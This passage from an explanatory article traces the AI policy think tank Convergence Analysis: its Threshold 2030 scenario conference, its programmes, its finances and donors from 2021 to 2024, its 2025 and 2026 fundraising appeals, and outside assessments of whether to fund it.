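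The organisers gave participants three scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI systems are better versions of those from 2024 and still need human direction. In the middle one, they outperform people on 95 per cent of well-defined tasks but struggle to combine tasks. In the most extreme, they can do all cognitive work at least as well as people. Participants had to set aside their own expectations and describe what each world would look like. On the second day, they drew diagrams of how AI might affect productivity, inequality and quality of life.

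For the extreme scenario, some participants imagined unemployment of 40 per cent and governments paying everyone a basic income. Their forecasts of what they actually expected were far milder: 9 per cent fewer programmers by 2030, 6 per cent more physicians, a 2 per cent increase in global unemployment and a stable share of income going to workers. The two sets of answers are compatible, because the first describes what would happen if AI became as capable as the scenario assumed. But a policymaker who read only the scenarios could easily mistake them for predictions. In the newsletter post *Threshold 2030*, about a class discussion of the report, a teacher described AI as an economic force "barreling toward us".

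The participants also found very little research on concrete policies for such an economy. Convergence responded with the AGI Social Contract, which in 2025 included a collection of expert essays and a fellowship for junior researchers. Other projects dealt with international security and with the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving within five years. Convergence questioned its own model, writing that normal academic research, advocacy and think tank operations might no longer be effective if AGI arrived that soon. Of the three original programmes, only AI Awareness still appears by name in the list of ongoing work for 2025.

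*The Manhattan Trap*, published in January 2025, argues that the reasons for the US to race towards superintelligence also make such a race extremely dangerous. It is Convergence's most popular post on the LessWrong topic page, with 92 points, while each of the regulatory reviews received 30 or fewer.

There is much less evidence of the programmes' work after spring 2025. The latest post on the topic page is Cheng's introduction to the AGI Social Contract, dated 10 April 2025. This does not prove that the work stopped, because Convergence may have published elsewhere and users do not always tag new posts. But after Cheng left, it was no longer clear that the largest project from the first year belonged to the organisation.

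## How the expansion was paid for and what donors were asked to give

Convergence depends on donations, and it received most of the money for its 2023 hiring two years earlier. Contributions rose from $500 in 2019 to $173,645 in 2020 and $809,396 in 2021, when the charity spent less than $60,000. The figures below come from the tax returns republished by Siviq.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end | Unrestricted part |
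|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $809,396 | $59,756 | $749,640 | $908,599 | $612,434 |
| 2022 | $251,000 | $136,198 | $114,802 | $1,023,401 | $565,058 |
| 2023 | $336,000 | $667,844 | −$331,697 | $691,704 | $102,451 |
| 2024 | $964,890 | $978,010 | −$13,120 | $678,584 | $678,584 |

Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes, and Convergence reported no debts at the end of any of these years. Donors can restrict a gift to a particular purpose, but the charity can spend unrestricted money on anything within its mission.

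### Paying for the team from savings

In 2023 Convergence spent $331,697 more than it received, and its unrestricted reserves fell by $462,607. The drop in reserves is almost the same as what it spent outside the two projects it sponsored, which was $284,517 on its own research and $183,290 on management. Savings therefore seem to have covered nearly the whole cost of the expansion in its first year. The management costs in Siviq's copy of the 2023 return include $31,717 for advertising, up from nothing the year before. Some of this may have gone on job advertisements, but the return contains no details.

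Convergence ended 2023 with $102,451 in unrestricted money, enough to cover less than three months of spending at that year's rate, or about six weeks at the 2024 rate. Yet Kristoffersson and Cheng did not explicitly ask for money when they announced the institute in March 2024.

They may have been less worried than the figure suggests, because earlier funders had made commitments that brought in $300,000 during 2024. Convergence also held $589,253 in restricted funds, some of which may have been available for AI work. For example, a grant for AI Clarity would count as restricted but could still pay the scenario researchers.

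### Tracing the donors

The returns do not name donors, but some of the totals match grants recorded elsewhere. In August 2023 Cause IQ added a $251,000 grant from Founders Pledge to its entry for Convergence, the same amount as the charity's contributions for 2022. It also lists $86,000 from Founders Pledge for the pandemic project and $250,000 from DAFgiving360, which add up to the $336,000 in contributions for 2023. DAFgiving360 manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities, so the listing does not show who the original donor was.

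The $86,000 probably came from Jaan Tallinn. In its list for the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023) recommended that he give the same sum to the same project, with Convergence as the receiving charity. Founders Pledge seems to have passed the money on. The $251,000 from the year before may also have been SFF money for sponsored projects.

The 2022 accounts fit this explanation. In Siviq's copy of that return, restricted funds grew by $162,178, although the sponsored projects spent $75,985. If only those projects used restricted money, donors must have restricted about $238,000 of the $251,000. The remaining 5 per cent could be a fee that Convergence kept for administration.

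All of this is inferred from matching totals, and the $250,000 gift is the least certain part. DAFgiving360's reporting year ran to June 2024, so Convergence may have received the gift in early 2024. It could then be part of the $300,000 from earlier commitments, and some other donation would have to account for the 2023 income.

SFF's 2023 list includes nothing for Convergence's own AI work, though SFF says the list covers only most of its recommendations. If the inferences are right, the 2022 donations went mainly to sponsored projects, and the only 2023 gift with a clear purpose was for pandemic research.

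This makes the donors of 2021 especially important. SFF had recommended $116,000 for Convergence's own work in the first half of that year, a small part of the total. The 2023 return gives more evidence, because US charities must calculate how much they rely on a few large private donors. They add up the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2 per cent of the charity's total support over five years, leaving out gifts from other public charities. For Convergence, the threshold was about $31,000 per donor, and the excess was $576,321, or 37 per cent of all contributions from 2019 to 2023.

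Founders Pledge and DAFgiving360 are public charities, so their grants would not count towards that sum. If they supplied all the income for 2022 and 2023, at least $400,000 of the money from 2021 must have come from large private donors. A small number of people or foundations probably made the expansion possible, but none of the returns identifies them.

### Income and spending in 2024

In its review of 2024, Convergence Analysis reported raising $800,000, most of it from institutions:

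| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earlier commitments | $300,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, call for proposals on power concentration | $280,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $87,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, Threshold 2030 | $77,000 |
| New individual donations | $50,000 |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, provided about 45 per cent of this money. Its grants were for a conference and for a call for proposals on a particular subject, so they may have given Convergence less freedom than the savings it used in 2023.

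Convergence's figure of $87,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may be too high. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a $67,000 recommendation for AI Clarity, with a $20,000 "speculation grant" in brackets, and Convergence's figure is the sum of the two. Speculation grants are advances that SFF pays before its advisers finish their evaluations. SFF explained in its 2023 announcement that it deducts an advance from the final grant if the advance is smaller, and its 2024 totals also count advances as part of the recommended money. On that reading, Convergence was due $67,000 in all.

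The tax return reports contributions of $964,890, about $165,000 more than the review. The return covers the whole charity, including the sponsored projects. It lists $20,000 next to the pandemic project, and this amount may be a donation to that project. The review also leaves out any fee for the research that the Future of Life Foundation commissioned. Convergence reported no income from services in 2024, so it would probably have recorded such a fee as a contribution. Neither document gives enough detail to explain the full difference.

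The two accounts of spending are closer. The review gives a budget of $950,000, made up of $768,000 for the team, $77,000 for Threshold 2030, $25,000 for travel and $80,000 for other costs, half of which went on publicity for DiCarlo's book. Without the sponsored projects, spending in the return comes to $922,752, within 3 per cent of the budget. The review's team figure is $107,000 higher than the return's "team fees", perhaps because the return includes some managers' pay in its $125,315 of miscellaneous management costs.

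Convergence's own research took 13 per cent of programme spending in 2022, 59 per cent in 2023 and 93 per cent in 2024. The share rose in 2024 partly because spending on the sponsored projects fell sharply. If that spending had stayed at its 2023 level, the share would have been 78 per cent.

### The appeal of March 2025

Convergence Analysis ended the review with an appeal for donations on the EA Forum. It budgeted $875,000 for 2025, including $825,000 for the team, and expected to run out of money in June. It had raised $200,000 from individuals in January and February, four times as much as it got from new individual donors in all of 2024. It needed another $440,000 to reach the end of the year and wanted a further $440,000 as a six-month reserve.

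These sums add up to the smallest of three requests. In the table, the cost per person-month is the full request divided by team size and number of months. This assumes all new staff start in July 2025, everyone works full-time, and the request covers all costs.

| Request | Team | Months | Money lasts into | Cost per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $880,000 | 9, no new hires | 12 | July 2026 | $8,148 |
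| $1,850,000 | 14, with 5 hires | 18 | January 2027 | $7,341 |
| $4,150,000 | 20, with 11 hires | 30 | January 2028 | $6,917 |

The middle request would pay for a communications director, a fundraising specialist, a senior researcher and two other researchers. The largest would pay for the communications director, the fundraising specialist, two senior researchers, five other researchers and two people in operations.

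The larger requests look cheaper per person, even though they include a director and senior researchers. At the rate of the smallest request, keeping the existing nine people for 18 months would cost $1.32 million. That leaves $530,000 for the five recruits, or about $5,900 each per month. The same calculation for the largest request also gives about $5,900. Convergence may have budgeted a fixed amount per recruit, or it may have planned to hire gradually. If new people cost as much as existing ones, the money would cover the five recruits if they started after an average of five months, and the eleven if they started after about eight.

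Convergence said that hiring a communications director would help its research reach decision-makers, and that more operations staff would free up time across the team. It wanted a fundraising specialist to find donors outside effective altruism and the existential risk field and to raise more than the job cost, but did not estimate how much. Convergence reported no fundraising expenses in its returns for 2022 to 2024.

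The requests also ranged in size from less than the charity had received in 2024 to about 1.6 times the total it had received from 2020 to 2024.

### Was the money about to run out?

The June deadline is hard to reconcile with the accounts. At the end of 2024, Convergence had $422,437 in cash and $256,147 in "other assets", which the return does not describe. The 2025 budget averages about $73,000 a month, so the cash alone would have lasted until late June, as the appeal said. But the $200,000 raised in January and February should have extended that to mid-September. If Convergence could also have spent the other assets, it would have had enough for all of 2025.

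One explanation is that Convergence left the new donations out of its estimate. Another is that much of the money belonged to the sponsored projects. Convergence had $589,253 in restricted funds at the start of 2024, and those projects spent only $55,258 during the year. The June deadline would make sense if Convergence's own team could not use about $440,000 of the charity's assets and new donations.

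This second explanation has a problem, because Convergence classified all its net assets as unrestricted at the end of 2024. That could be a mistake in the return. If so, most of the restricted money held at launch was probably never available for the AI programmes, and the new institute began with very little money of its own. A donor considering one of the larger requests would have had good reason to ask how much of the balance Convergence could use.

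### Arguments for and against funding Convergence

Convergence argued to donors that a small team with a budget of $950,000 had influenced regulation and started new areas of research, and that its work on the economics of advanced AI was highly neglected. The evidence for its influence on policy is thin, as the previous section showed, but the AI Scenarios Network was useful to at least one outside think tank. Convergence also said it was confident that it could double its team effectively, but it did not set targets for what the additional researchers would achieve.

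The clearest outside assessment came a few months before the appeal, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had advised SFF in its 2024 round. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) recommended funding Convergence's scenario planning because concrete scenarios seemed very valuable and it was unclear who else was producing them. Mowshowitz was less interested in the governance and public awareness programmes because many other groups did similar work and some looked like better choices.

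Mowshowitz had "medium" confidence in the recommendation, meaning that donors should do more of their own research. This was still a positive judgement, since most SFF applicants did not make the list. Mowshowitz also warned that advisers had too little time to investigate applicants properly. The scenario work had more competition than the comment about it suggests. Mowshowitz recommended with high confidence both the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and runs a tabletop exercise about it, and the scenario game Intelligence Rising.

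Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) followed a similar pattern. SFF's advisers estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and an algorithm turns the estimates into recommended grants. In 2024 the advisers worked in three groups. The Main Track recommended most of the money, but none for AI Clarity. SFF lists $48,000 for AI Clarity from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three advisers, and $19,000 from a simulated adviser that averaged everyone's estimates. The AI Futures Project received a recommendation of $505,000.

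The Main Track's advisers were choosing among many applicants with a limited budget, so a zero does not mean they thought the work was bad. Mowshowitz had found more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and nearly all the applicants wanted to grow. But the result suggests that support for Convergence among these advisers was narrow. That support also came with a preference for scenario planning, while the appeal asked for money for the whole institute. By then Convergence's largest project was the AGI Social Contract, so a donor persuaded by Mowshowitz would have had to check how much scenario work a general donation would still fund.

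A donor who shared Convergence's own doubts about the future of think tanks might prefer to give quickly to a small team that could change direction, rather than fund a much larger one until 2028. But a team with only a few months of funding has to spend time raising money, which leaves less time to try something new.

### After June 2025

Convergence kept working beyond June 2025, but apparently on a much smaller scale than it had hoped. The best evidence is a later appeal on Manifund, a site where donors pledge money to charitable projects and get it back if a project misses its minimum goal. The appeal, *AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*, is undated but seems to be from spring 2026, since it mentions a consultation round planned for April and funding that would end in May.

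This time Convergence asked for $250,000 for one project, which would set out what governments need in place before artificial general intelligence arrives and show how different measures support or conflict with one another. Nationalising AI companies, for instance, might secure democratic control but also make it easier for a government to become authoritarian. The team had drafted nine objectives after consulting more than 30 experts. The money would pay for another round of consultation, a workshop, studies of American and European policy, and an online tool.

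Gwyn Glasser led the project, with support from McKernon and Kristoffersson. Bullock, by then at Americans for Responsible Innovation, was an outside adviser. Over the previous year, private donations and another SFF speculation grant had provided enough money for about one full-time researcher. So SFF and some other funders had continued to support Convergence's work after the 2025 appeal, though the page does not list the amounts.

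The new appeal was more specific about results. Convergence wanted at least three government AI safety institutes or similar agencies to use its tools, and 80 per cent of the experts it consulted to endorse the final objectives. It also listed people who had asked for the work, including staff at the US Department of Defense and officials from the Dutch and South Korean AI safety institutes. If accurate, the list is a good sign of demand, but it comes from Convergence, and asking for the work does not commit an official to using it.

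According to Manifund, the project would probably pause indefinitely without new money. It is unclear how much the appeal raised or whether the work continued after May 2026. There is no sign that Convergence hired the communications director, the fundraising specialist or other staff it proposed in 2025, and at least three of its original six researchers had left by late 2026. The appeal covers a single project, so it does not show the size of the whole organisation. But a group that had raised enough to grow to 14 or 20 people would probably not have needed a public appeal to keep one researcher's project going.
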